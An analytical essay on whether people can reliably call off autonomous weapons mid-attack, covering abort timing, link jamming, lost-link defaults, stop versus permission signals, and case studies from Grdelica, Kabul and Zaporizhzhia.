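| Speed | 40 m/s | 250 m/s |
| Distance at which the error is visible | 800 m | 2,000 m |
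| Time to impact | 20 s | 8 s |
| Total delay | 10 s | 10 s |
| Time needed to turn away | 3.75 s (the last 150 m) | Irrelevant, as the command arrives too late |
| Time to spare | 6.25 s | None |

The drone's supervisor has 16.25 seconds to abort the attack and uses 10. The missile hits 2 seconds before an abort command could take effect, even though its error was visible from more than twice as far away as the drone's. For an abort to be possible, the missile's error would have to be visible from more than 2,500 metres plus the distance it needs to turn, compared with 550 metres for the drone, including the turn.

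The time needed to turn depends on how far the weapon has to move its point of impact and how sharply it can manoeuvre. A drone that can accelerate sideways at 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, shifts its impact point by about 50 metres in 3.75 seconds, but by only 14 metres in 2 seconds. A 14-metre shift might spare a tractor in a field, but it would not save a terraced house from a large warhead.

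The drone's margin of 6.25 seconds could also be lost to a phone call to a superior, before anyone had explained the problem. The calculation assumes that the error was visible from 800 metres. If the target really is an armoured vehicle and a child walks up to it when the drone is 200 metres away, the same supervisor has only 5 seconds before impact and cannot stop the attack.

Designers can lengthen the window by making the weapon fly more slowly, giving it a better camera or having it wait. If the drone circled its chosen target once at a radius of 200 metres before diving, the circuit would take about 31 seconds, three times the total delay in the example. In that time, the target might drive off or its defenders might shoot the drone down. The extra half-minute seems worth that risk when the target is a parked lorry, but a gun defending a ship against an incoming missile can't wait that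 long.

### The chance that every step works

Even when there is enough time, any of the steps may fail. Suppose an autonomous weapon has begun a mistaken attack and the steps have these chances of success:

- The link carries both the picture and the command: 0.9.
- The supervisor notices the error: 0.8.
- The supervisor makes the right decision in time: 0.8.
- The weapon obeys: 0.99.

Multiplying them gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.57. The supervisor would therefore stop about 57 of every 100 mistaken attacks, even though no single step fails more than one time in five. The inputs are invented, but the calculation helps to show which improvements would matter most. Increasing the chance that the weapon carries out the abort command from 0.99 to 0.999, the level required at test ranges, raises the result only from 57.0 to 57.5 per cent. Increasing the chance that the supervisor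 notices the error from 0.8 to 0.95 raises it to about 68 per cent.

Multiplying the figures is correct only if each one is the chance that a step works when the earlier steps have worked. Engineers who test the link on one day and the supervisors on another will instead have the average success rate for each step. If the four figures are averages of this kind, the true total could be anywhere from 49 to 80 per cent. It is lowest if the failures never coincide, so that each one prevents a different abort, and highest if they coincide as much as possible, so that the link fails only in attacks that the supervisor would have missed anyway.

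Correlated failures may therefore improve the average, but only by concentrating failures in the worst conditions, which may also be when the software makes mistakes. Smoke that causes the software to misidentify a tractor also obscures the supervisor's view. If smoke halves the chance of noticing the error to 0.4, the total falls to about 29 per cent, even if the supervisor did very well in trials on clear days. Jamming can also cut the links to a whole group of drones at once, leaving their supervisors unable to correct any of them.

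### The train on the Grdelica bridge

The following two strikes show how much people manage to notice and stop once an attack is under way. Neither is a test of autonomous weapons, because people chose the targets and fired the weapons in both.

On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A five-carriage passenger train came onto the bridge while the bomb was in flight, and the bomb cut one carriage in half. The aircraft then circled back and launched a second bomb at the opposite end of the bridge, and that bomb also hit the train. The ICTY committee reported ten or more deaths. Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* reports at least 12.

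General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, gave the alliance's account the next day and showed the cockpit video to support it. Clark said the pilot had launched the bomb from many miles away and was watching the aim point on a five-inch screen. The pilot saw the train with "less than a second to go", when the bomb was already locked on and he could no longer divert it.

Ekkehard Wenz, a German who sent the tribunal a technical report, disputed the video's playback speed and argued that the crew had considerably more time. The World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan outlet, published a simple version of the argument. In the video, 2.3 seconds pass between the train's appearance and the impact, which would mean that the train was travelling at 300 kilometres per hour. If its actual speed was at most 100 kilometres per hour, the crew had at least 6.9 seconds. The arithmetic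 is correct, but the result depends on the train's assumed speed.

The committee did not need to settle the dispute. It reasoned that even on Wenz's estimate, the person guiding the bomb probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds to react, in a fast aircraft and with several other things to do. Wenz also believed that the crew had deliberately aimed at the train. The committee disagreed, because the cross hairs stayed on the bridge throughout and the train became visible only while the bomb was falling. It did not find a sufficient basis to investigate the first bomb.

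If Clark was right, there was no usable abort window. If the crew had 7 seconds, someone who noticed the train at once and decided within 3 or 4 seconds might have had time to steer the bomb away, provided it still accepted commands, because the crew had no satellite delay and no need to ask a superior. Another NATO pilot did steer a weapon away from a church that same month, but he had seen the church in time. The man at Grdelica, by Clark's account, was concentrating on one point of the bridge.

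The shortage of time in flight is a much weaker excuse for the second bomb, because the crew knew before launching it that they had hit a train. Clark explained that the pilot believed he still had to destroy the bridge and aimed at the end opposite the side the train had come from. Smoke and cloud then hid the target, and the train had slid forward. However, the committee cites an estimate that the bridge was only 50 metres long. A five-carriage train is normally longer than that, so aiming at the other end gave the passengers little protection.

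The committee's members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in launching the second bomb, but they agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. Their disagreement is understandable, because the bridge was a lawful target and the crew may have thought the far end was clear. Still, it is hard to see why the attack could not wait. The bridge was a fixed target, so the crew could have held the bomb until the smoke cleared or asked for new orders. They needed no special equipment to call off the attack while the bomb was still on the aircraft.

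### The car in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a Reaper drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota in a courtyard in Kabul. US forces believed the driver was about to attack the airport, where a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops three days earlier. The driver was an aid worker, and the missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

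General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said in his account of the strike that analysts had followed the car for about eight hours (U.S. Central Command, 2021). It pulled into the courtyard at 4:51 p.m., and the missile hit it at 4:53. The strike cell, the team that carried out the attack, reported two adult men at the scene. When the team reviewed the footage afterwards, it found a few partly hidden figures moving in the courtyard.

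The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, later found that a child had been visible about two minutes before the launch. According to KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, Said was certain that the strike cell had not noticed. Two minutes is 12 times the total delay in the drone example, so the strike cell would have had time to act if it had noticed the child on its screens.

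Three unnamed sources told CNN that just after the launch, the CIA urgently warned that civilians were probably in the area and that there might be children in the car (Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand, *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*). The missile struck seconds later. The CIA declined to comment to CNN, so the timing of the warning rests on these sources. The New York Times confirmed that a CIA drone had observed children moments before impact (Khan, 2023, *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*). The newspaper also obtained 66 pages of a military investigation, which mention another surveillance drone but do not specify what it observed.

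If they are right, the CIA's observers saw what the strike cell had missed but had no quick way to stop the missile. Lillis and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the military had told the intelligence agencies that it had decided to fire. A laser-guided missile follows a spot of laser light on the target, so the crew could in principle have moved the spot and sent the missile elsewhere. But the warning would first have had to pass from one organisation to another and reach the crew with several seconds to spare. A second observer helps only if they can speak directly to whoever controls the weapon, or can stop it themselves.

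The Department of the Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a summary of Said's findings, attributes the civilian casualties to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and finds no violation of the law of war. It recommends that those involved in a strike share more of what they know during the strike, and that the military review how it checks for civilians beforehand.

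The team could also have waited. Khan reports that one person told investigators that new intelligence before the strike indicated the airport attack would not come until the next day. But officers were worried about losing the car, and McKenzie thought it could reach the airport within moments. He described the operation as "not a rushed strike" but also spoke of "extreme time pressure". Both descriptions fit his timeline, since the team had watched the car for eight hours and the courtyard for two minutes.

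## Can the signal reach the weapon?

The team watching the courtyard in Kabul had live video and a missile that its crew could, in principle, have steered away. Against an enemy with jammers, a supervisor may be unable to see the target or call off the attack, because the video and the stop command both depend on a link that the enemy has good reason to jam.

### What each half of the link has to carry

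The downlink carries pictures and data from the weapon to the supervisor, and the uplink carries commands back.

The downlink has to carry enough data for a person to judge the scene, and the amount depends on the kind of error they need to catch. To show that a supposed military target is a tractor, the weapon may need to send only one sharp image of the small patch of the frame around it. Showing a change after launch, such as soldiers leaving a bus, takes video or at least a series of images. Compressing the video saves data but blurs small details, such as a child half hidden behind a wall.

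An abort command needs very little capacity because it only has to identify the weapon, state the order, and include a code proving that the order is genuine. Without the code, the enemy could stop the weapon with a forged message. The uplink must still be dependable enough to deliver the command within the abort window. The supervisor also needs a confirmation from the weapon, since silence could mean that the command was lost.

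Sparrow and Lucas discuss reducing communication by having the weapon contact a supervisor only when its software estimates that the risk of hitting an illegitimate target is above a set threshold. They object that estimating this risk may be no easier than identifying the target. If the software classifies a tractor as an armoured vehicle with 99 per cent confidence, the weapon does not contact the supervisor. The scheme therefore helps only with targets that the software rates as doubtful.

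### Hills, relays and jammers

Radio signals of the kind that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so hills, buildings and the curve of the earth block them. Over flat ground, a drone 14 kilometres from a ground-level antenna has to stay about 15 metres up to remain in view, and one 25 kilometres away has to stay about 49 metres up. Rooftops and trees raise both figures. A drone diving into a street may therefore lose contact near the end of its attack, when an abort is most urgent.

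A relay, such as a second drone overhead or a satellite, can carry the signal over an obstacle, but the link fails if the relay is lost. Russian troops used Starlink satellite terminals without authorisation until SpaceX, which runs the service, cut them off in February 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, they then relied more heavily on mesh networks, in which nearby drones pass on each other's signals. A mesh can route signals around one lost drone, but probably not around several lost at once. The Starlink cutoff also shows that a company's decision can break a supervisor's link without any enemy jamming or attack.

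A jammer drowns out a signal by transmitting noise on the same frequency. Its advantage depends on power and distance. In open air, with simple antennas, the strength of the jamming relative to the command, as the drone receives them, is:

(jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (operator's distance ÷ jammer's distance)²

Suppose a drone is 14 kilometres from its operator and 1 kilometre from its target, and a jammer as powerful as the operator's transmitter stands next to the target. The jamming signal reaching the drone is 14², or 196, times as strong as the command.

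Engineers can recover much of this by sending the command slowly, so that each bit carries more energy. A command sent 10,000 times more slowly than the video has 10,000 times the energy per bit. If the command fails at the distance where the jamming cancels this gain, it gets through until the drone is 140 metres from the jammer. In the earlier example, the drone could no longer turn away within the last 150 metres anyway, so the jammer would not reduce the supervisor's chance to stop the attack. But a jammer with 33 times the operator's power would block the command from 800 metres, where the error first became visible in that example, and the supervisor would have no chance to stop the attack. The figures are invented and real radios are more complicated, but the example shows why a stop command can survive a good deal of jamming, and why the outcome depends on how much power the defender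 puts next to the target.

The live video has no such reserve, because it can't be sent 10,000 times more slowly. It has some protection when the jammer is on the ground, since the jammer may be below the horizon for the operator's receiver while the drone, higher up, is still in view. If the jammer is on a hill or an aircraft, the video is likely to fail before a well-designed command channel does. The supervisor can then still send a stop command but can't see what the weapon's camera sees.

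### Transmitting gives away a position

Anyone with a suitable receiver can locate the source of a radio signal, so the downlink exposes the weapon's position and the uplink exposes the operator's. Hindustan Times notes that a drone without a control link does not reveal its operator's position. Staying hidden may matter more than the drone to a crew within range of enemy artillery.

Continuous video exposes the weapon for as long as it flies, while an abort command reveals less because it is short and rare. An army could build a weapon that receives commands but never transmits. People could still call it off if they learned of an error another way, such as from a surveillance aircraft. Recalling it after a ceasefire would be easy, because people would know about the ceasefire without video from the weapon. Stopping a mistaken attack on a tractor would be much harder unless another camera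 covered the same field.

### Under water

These problems are worst for submersibles. Seawater absorbs radio so strongly that ordinary signals barely penetrate it. Sound travels much further, but it can carry little data and moves at only about 1,500 metres per second, some 200,000 times slower than radio.

Suppose an autonomous weapon has just launched a torpedo at a vessel, and the supervisor's ship is 15 kilometres from the weapon. The weapon's report takes 10 seconds to arrive, and the reply takes another 10. If the supervisor needs 8 seconds to notice the error and decide, as in the earlier example, the reply arrives 28 seconds after the weapon sent its report. A torpedo running at 20 metres per second covers 560 metres in that time. If it started 5 kilometres from its target, it runs for 250 seconds, so the delay alone would not rule out an abort, assuming the torpedo itself could receive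 the order.

The small capacity is a more serious obstacle. Underwater weapons recognise ships largely by sound, and a weapon could compress what it has heard into a few words giving the ship's type, course and speed. A supervisor could then check whether such a ship ought to be there, but not whether the software had recognised it correctly, since the message would contain only the software's conclusion.

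Many navies might not want to use an underwater link even if it worked perfectly. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment* (2015), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), distinguishes between whether communication is possible and whether it is desirable. Silence helps a submersible hide and gives the enemy less opportunity to jam it or take it over. It also stops its owners from updating its mission, checking its condition or even knowing where it is. Sparrow and Lucas go further and argue that an unmanned submersible must be able to operate autonomously to be effective, because any emission may reveal its presence and location. If a supervisor had to approve or veto its targets in real time, the submersible would need to transmit when it is close to an enemy.

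Better technology may extend the range of underwater links, as UNIDIR expects, but it won't remove this conflict. The risks of silence grow with the length of the mission. A submersible that lies in wait for months may outlast the political aim it was sent to serve, or the war itself. Its library of ship sounds also goes out of date, because ships sound different as their parts wear out or after a refit. The American Captor, a moored mine that releases a torpedo when a matching ship passes, already relies on a library that nobody updates once the mine is in place.

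Sparrow and Lucas point out that surface boats are easier to supervise than submersibles because radio works on the surface. A navy might therefore reasonably accept a rule requiring overwatch for its surface drones but resist it for its submersibles.

### A cable instead of a radio

A drone can also stay connected to its operator through an optical fibre that it unwinds behind it in flight. Russia was the first to use such drones on a large scale, according to Hindustan Times. An enemy cannot jam the cable, and the drone emits no radio signal for a direction finder to pick up. The fibre has ample capacity in both directions, so the operator has a clear picture until impact and can break off the attack while the drone still has room to turn.

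The drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches. A longer cable needs a heavier spool, which leaves less capacity for batteries or explosive, and the fibre can snag on a tree or break when a vehicle drives over it. A cable therefore suits a short flight towards a known position much better than a six-hour search for lorries. It also removes most of the reason for letting software choose the target, because the operator can see well enough to choose it.

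### Why drones in Ukraine finish the attack alone

OSW's *Game of drones* (2025) explains that drones matter to Ukraine partly because they offset Russia's superiority in conventional firepower, especially artillery. Both armies jam the front so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets. One response is to improve the control link with cables, mesh networks and better radios. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) describes new Ukrainian attack drones with interchangeable radio units, so crews can adapt them to the frequencies in use on their part of the front.

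The other response is to make drones less dependent on the link. Last-mile autonomy keeps a drone on its chosen target after jamming cuts the connection. Russia's Tyuvik light attack drones use it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that their developers announced serial production in May 2025, and that the drones are meant to work without satellite navigation or contact with a pilot once the operator has chosen the target.

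Ukraine has adopted the technique quickly. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in September 2026, claims that successful strikes using AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The ratio doesn't show how many strikes there were, and the ministry is promoting technology it is buying. Still, an increase is believable because guidance modules have become cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, sells one from $150 and says it raises hit rates two to five times while adding 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a drone.

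The ministry stresses that a human still decides on each strike, but this leaves open whether anyone can reverse the decision. In the trials that accompanied its announcement, each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* reports that a company passed if its drone hit at least twice in three attempts, and that six of the seven companies did. A drone that hits half the time would have an even chance of passing, so the trial was a fairly lenient test of accuracy. A company could also pass without showing that its drone would obey a late order to turn away.

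At 40 metres per second, as in the earlier example, the weapon covers the last 500 metres in 12.5 seconds. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* mentions target recognition that can lock on from up to 2 kilometres away, a distance that would take 50 seconds to cover. If jamming cuts the link just after the lock, nobody can call off the attack during that time, even though a person chose the target. Better guidance lets the operator hand over control earlier, so the attack may run for longer without anyone able to stop it.

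Some links do hold up against jamming. In other Ukrainian trials in 2026, new attack drones from eight manufacturers hit targets up to 25 kilometres away despite active jamming, according to the ministry's results in Korabelov.info's *Next-generation Ukrainian FPV drones strike targets at 25 km despite electronic warfare*. But a drone can do this either with a radio that better resists jamming or by steering itself when the radio fails, and only the better radio would help a supervisor call it off.

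### Tests of full autonomy

Both countries have also tried drones that choose their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested such a system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which relays his account, adds that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots*, citing an official quoted in New Scientist, calls what seems to be the same event a one-off experiment.

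Tom's Hardware reports that Russia spent months testing self-targeting on a loitering munition called the V2U, then in May 2026 test-flew the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone it produces in large numbers, with AI guidance. By late October, Ukrainian forces were detecting dozens of Molniyas a day near Zaporizhzhia that could navigate by landmarks and find targets themselves, according to Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president (UA.News, *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*). On 2 December, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). However, only some of the Russian designs can select a target without an operator, so a report of autonomous guidance may mean only that a drone can navigate without satellites.

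Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, told the BBC that the drones' automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). If a drone has no link, nobody can correct these errors in flight.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. One hit the wall of an apartment building on its approach and exploded near people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died later of their injuries. Ukraine's state news agency at first reported two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026).

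The New York Times published its investigation seven weeks later. *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, sets out the evidence point by point. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, from the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, adds several reservations. Together with the other reports, they support the following account.

| Finding | Who established it | What remains open |
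|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator | Ukrainian investigators, from wreckage | A drone without an antenna could simply be following a programmed route |
| The group transmitted no radio signals | Ukrainian air-defence officials | Radio silence is equally compatible with a programmed route |
| Recovered drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars | Reporters photographed modules in two drones, and Nvidia confirmed the product | The photographs do not show the drone that killed the three civilians |
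| The module held terrain images for navigation, and code for the classes of object to attack, including propane tanks | Ukrainian specialists, who could read it because it had no encryption | Code shows what a drone could attack, but not what this one selected |
| The drone was probably heading for the station's propane tanks | Ukrainian experts, by inference | It hit a wall before reaching any target |

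The case for autonomous targeting rests mainly on the code, since the missing antennas and the silence show only that nobody was steering. The evidence linking the code to the fatal drone is less direct. Meduza reports that officials said the unencrypted module came from the drone that struck the city, while Rzeczpospolita states that the two drones its reporters saw had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Both can be true, but then the public has to rely on the officials' account of the module from the fatal drone. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, though Rzeczpospolita reports that she made this conditional on the findings being confirmed.

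If the findings are right, nobody could have called off the attack, because a drone without an antenna cannot receive a command. People on the ground have had to protect themselves in other ways. Zaporizhzhia now has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and Tom's Hardware describes plastic sheeting set at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

A switch might not have saved the three people, because the operators had sent the drones to a petrol station. A supervisor who shared their aim would have had no reason to spare it, and might have used a working link to steer around the building and hit the tanks. Overwatch would have been most likely to help if the supervisor had accepted the station as a target but objected to the risk to the flats. That supervisor would have had to watch the flight path as well as the choice of target, because the immediate cause of the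 deaths was a collision and the software may have recognised the tanks correctly.

Russia's newer jet-powered drones show how an army can use a link to hit its targets more effectively. In Reuters' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*, Yuriy Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, said their main danger was that an operator could change their route and altitude in flight. The report also describes one of these drones hitting the office of the head of Ukraine's security service. An operator who can redirect a drone towards that office could also redirect it away from a block of flats, but having the link doesn't ensure that they will.

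### The link dilemma

Even for an army that wants to spare civilian objects, the Ukrainian experience suggests an argument against relying on overwatch:

1. Armies give weapons autonomy largely because links fail or give away positions.
2. To stop a mistaken attack, a supervisor needs a current picture and a command that arrives in time.
3. If the link can provide both, a person could control the weapon through it, and autonomy is unnecessary.
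4. If the link cannot provide both, nobody can rely on the abort.
5. So overwatch is dependable only where the weapon did not need to be autonomous.

Sparrow and Lucas come close to this conclusion. They think supervision may work against technologically unsophisticated enemies, who cannot disrupt radio signals or attack communications infrastructure, but is unlikely to be attractive in the longer term.

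A stop command needs far less communication capacity than remote control, so the third step is false as it stands. Flying a drone by hand takes continuous video and constant small corrections with little delay, while stopping it may take a few images and one short message. The US Air Force gives an example of how much a few orders can do. It says that in October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave general tactical instructions to an uncrewed YFQ-44A jet in flight, and that the jet's own software carried them out.

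A link that lets a supervisor abort an attack will usually also let them approve each target, even if it is too poor for flying the weapon by hand. A supervisor who can see enough to veto a target can also see enough to approve one, and an approval is as short a message as a veto. An army that keeps a person on the loop over such a link needs a reason other than the link's capacity for not putting that person in the loop. It may want the attack to go ahead if the message fails to arrive, or it may not want to wait for an answer.

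A military may also want autonomy because it is short of people. One operator can fly only one drone by hand but might supervise several, so autonomy could be worth having even with a perfect link. The US Navy has used software that lets one person oversee a group of robot boats. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed more than 200 drones under a single soldier, though nobody has independently verified the claim. Supervising several weapons at once puts more strain on the link, however. Ten weapons that stream video need ten times the capacity of one. If each sends images only when it is about to attack, the average load is small, but weapons that arrive together, as the six drones did at Zaporizhzhia, would all send images at once. One person might also be unable to attend to them all.

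Finally, most weapons have a connection that fails intermittently. An abort that works most of the time is better than no abort, but the link needs to work during attacks, and its average availability over the flight may be a poor guide to that. A drone that searches for six hours and has contact for 90 per cent of the time is out of contact for 36 minutes. Those minutes could easily include every attack it makes, because defenders put their jammers next to the things they expect an enemy to attack.

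An army can make use of the periods when the signal gets through. The drone could send its images from outside the jammed area and wait there for a person to look at them before it goes in. This works only if the drone stays out when no answer comes. If the last 2 kilometres are jammed, the drone then flies unsupervised for 50 seconds, in which time a bus at 50 kilometres an hour travels nearly 700 metres. The risk from this gap is real on a busy road but small if the target is a gun in an empty field, and it is much smaller than the risk from six unsupervised hours over a town.

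## What should the weapon do when the link is lost?

Before a drone flies into a jammed area, somebody has to decide its lost-link behaviour, which is what it will do if no message arrives. If the link fails, a drone set to carry on attacking will do so unsupervised, while one set to break off will stop as if it had received an abort command.

### Seven possible defaults

| Default | What it protects | What it costs the user | How it can cause harm |
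|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | The mission | The chance to correct a mistake | Every later error goes unchecked |
| Continue only against an approved target | Objects that nobody has approved | Targets that appear after the link fails | The approved target may no longer be military |
| Hold and retry | Everything below, while the fuel lasts | Time, fuel and exposure to air defences | The weapon may run out of fuel over people |
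| Return | The target area | The mission, and perhaps the secrecy of the launch site | A live warhead flies back over towns and friendly troops |
| Land | The target, and perhaps the weapon | A weapon that the enemy may capture | Live explosive lies where anyone can find it |
| Disarm | People near the point of impact, from the blast | The attack, and usually the weapon | A heavy object still falls, with explosive inside |
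| Self-destruct | The weapon's secrets, and people who might later find it | The weapon | Fragments and debris hit whatever is below |

Holding only postpones the decision. A drone with ten minutes of battery left can fly about 19 of the 31-second circles in the earlier example, and if the link is still down by then, it needs another default.

In Ukraine, weapons with last-mile autonomy continue only against an approved target when the link is lost, and the US Department of Defense wrote a similar rule into its directive on autonomy in weapons. The rule stops the software from choosing a new target. But soldiers can get off an approved bus in under a minute, so the approval should expire quickly. The software also has to keep tracking the same vehicle, because if it loses a lorry behind a building and locks on to the next one that appears, it will attack a target nobody approved.

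An American military safety briefing published by NDIA, a defence-industry association, lists unsafe returns to base among the hazards of unmanned systems. A returning weapon may arrive armed among people who are not expecting it, and an enemy who follows it learns where its crew is. A munition built for a one-way flight may be unable to land.

For the last three defaults, much depends on where the weapon is when the link fails. If the jammer is in a town, a drone that drops or blows itself up as soon as it loses contact will tend to come down among residents. Flying first to open ground that its crew chose before launch would usually be safer.

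Designers also have to decide which default takes priority. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed one rule that makes a weapon disarm itself when it can no longer move, and another that makes it destroy itself. The same design cancels all pending actions if two rules apply at once so, read literally, it would leave an immobile weapon neither disarmed nor destroyed.

No default action will work if the fault that cut the link has also disabled the aircraft. In August 2011, a controller in California lost all links to a Global Hawk, a large American drone relaying communications over Afghanistan. It flew on until ordinary turbulence threw it out of control, then fell from 51,000 feet onto uninhabited ground, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash*. Investigators could not find a clear cause.

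### Stop signals and permission signals

An army can use a weapon that attacks unless it receives a stop signal, or one that attacks only while it keeps receiving a permission signal. The choice matters little if the link works and the supervisor is alert, because the supervisor can end a mistaken attack either way. If no signal arrives, the first kind of weapon continues its attack and the second stops.

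| What goes wrong | Under a stop signal | Under a permission signal |
|---|---|---|
| The link fails | The attack goes ahead, even if it is a mistake | The attack ends when the last permission expires |
| The enemy jams the link | The attack goes ahead, and nobody can call it off | The attack ends, even if the target is lawful |
| The supervisor is distracted | The attack goes ahead | The attack ends if the supervisor has to renew permission by hand, but goes ahead if the console renews it automatically |

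As the last row shows, an army could adopt a permission signal and lose half its benefit. If the console sends "permitted" every second until someone presses a button to stop it, a supervisor who has fallen asleep is still authorising attacks. The signal guards against inattention only if a person has to keep doing something, such as holding down a switch.

A permission signal doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each target. A supervisor could authorise attacks on any armoured vehicle within a certain square kilometre and keep renewing that authorisation. The software would still choose which vehicle to attack, so the weapon would be autonomous.

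Designers must also choose how long each permission lasts. Suppose the console sends a permission message every second, and the drone from the earlier example, flying at 40 metres per second, breaks off after five seconds without one. It travels 200 metres in that time and needs another 150 metres to turn away. The drone therefore turns away in time only if it is more than 350 metres from the tractor when jamming starts.

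Breaking off after a single missed message would reduce the 350 metres to 190, but it would also end many lawful attacks needlessly. If the link loses one message in ten at random, a drone has an 88 per cent chance of missing at least one during a 20-second approach. Its chance of missing five in a row is about 1 in 7,000. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so the chance of missing five in a row is probably higher.

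### The military cost of a permission signal

If a weapon needs a permission signal to attack, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link. The jammer protects every military target within range, as well as civilian objects such as tractors, and the enemy can use it again the next day. Armies that want autonomy because it keeps drones useful under jamming therefore have a reason to refuse such a rule.

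If drones need a permission signal to attack, the number of lawful attacks an army gives up for each mistake it prevents depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose jamming cuts off 100 drones that are each about to attack something, and five of them have selected a civilian object. Without the signal, none of them attacks, so the army gives up 95 lawful attacks to prevent five mistakes, or 19 for each mistake. If 30 have selected a civilian object, the army gives up 70 lawful attacks to prevent 30 mistakes, or just over two for each.

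Some of those lawful attacks are only delayed, because a drone that returns can fly again and a parked lorry may still be there tomorrow. A gun defending a ship can't put off firing at an incoming threat, so the case for requiring a permission signal is much weaker for that kind of weapon.

Relying on a stop signal puts people near the target at risk. If the defenders jam the link to protect a depot, they also cut off the only person who could call off an attack on the house next door.

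An army might combine the two by letting the weapon continue without contact against radars and tanks, which are military by nature, and requiring permission for everything else. This would protect the bus that soldiers have just left, because the weapon would always need permission to attack a bus. It would not protect the farmer whose tractor the software has classified as an armoured vehicle, because the rule depends on how the software classifies the target.

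### Why the switch must be authenticated

On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk on a test flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California received a flight-termination command that a second Air Force team, more than 100 miles away, was trying out for another Global Hawk test. The drone shut down its engine and set its flaps for a fatal spiral, according to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*. It rolled onto its back at 400 miles per hour and dived into the desert.

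FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, traced the signal to Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The two bases were in different training areas, each of which managed its own radio frequencies, and the drone was flying high enough to receive signals from both. It received both an "arm" and a "destruct" command, according to NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system* (1999), so splitting the order into two steps did not prevent the accident. The project's director later said the termination method had been changed.

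No enemy was involved, and the termination equipment worked as designed, but the drone could not detect that the order was meant for another aircraft. Authentication has to establish that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, is meant for this particular weapon, and is current. Without the last check, an enemy could record a genuine message and resend it later.

A forged stop order ends a lawful attack, whereas a forged permission could start or prolong an attack that the supervisor never authorised. Musandu warns that tampering with a weapon's safety switch could cause the weapon to fire.

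Strict checks may also reject a genuine order that arrives damaged. Wrongly rejecting a stop order is worse than wrongly rejecting permission to attack, because the weapon may hit a school bus rather than just miss a chance to attack. It therefore makes sense to demand more proof for a permission than for a stop. The proof for a stop still can't be too weak, because if an enemy could easily forge stop orders, crews would soon disable the stop function or abandon the weapons that have it.

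### What the law already requires of mines

Armies and navies have long used weapons with no link. A mine attacks whatever sets it off, and once the crew that laid it has left, nobody can signal it to stop when the war ends. Sparrow and Lucas ask what an autonomous torpedo is "but a 'swimming' mine". The mine treaties don't generally cover drones, but they show what states have been willing to accept for weapons that nobody supervises.

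Hague Convention VIII of 1907 regulates naval mines that explode on contact. Its preamble concedes that states could not then ban them. Article 1, in the text published by the U.S. Department of State, has three rules:

- An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its moorings.
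- A torpedo must become harmless if it misses its mark.

The rule for unanchored mines is close to a lost-link default, since it requires them to become harmless within an hour after human control ends. That limit would be far too long for a drone, though. In an hour, a mine drifting at 2 kilometres an hour travels 2 kilometres, while a drone flying at 40 metres per second travels 144 kilometres. The drone would have to become harmless within 50 seconds to travel no farther than the mine while still armed.

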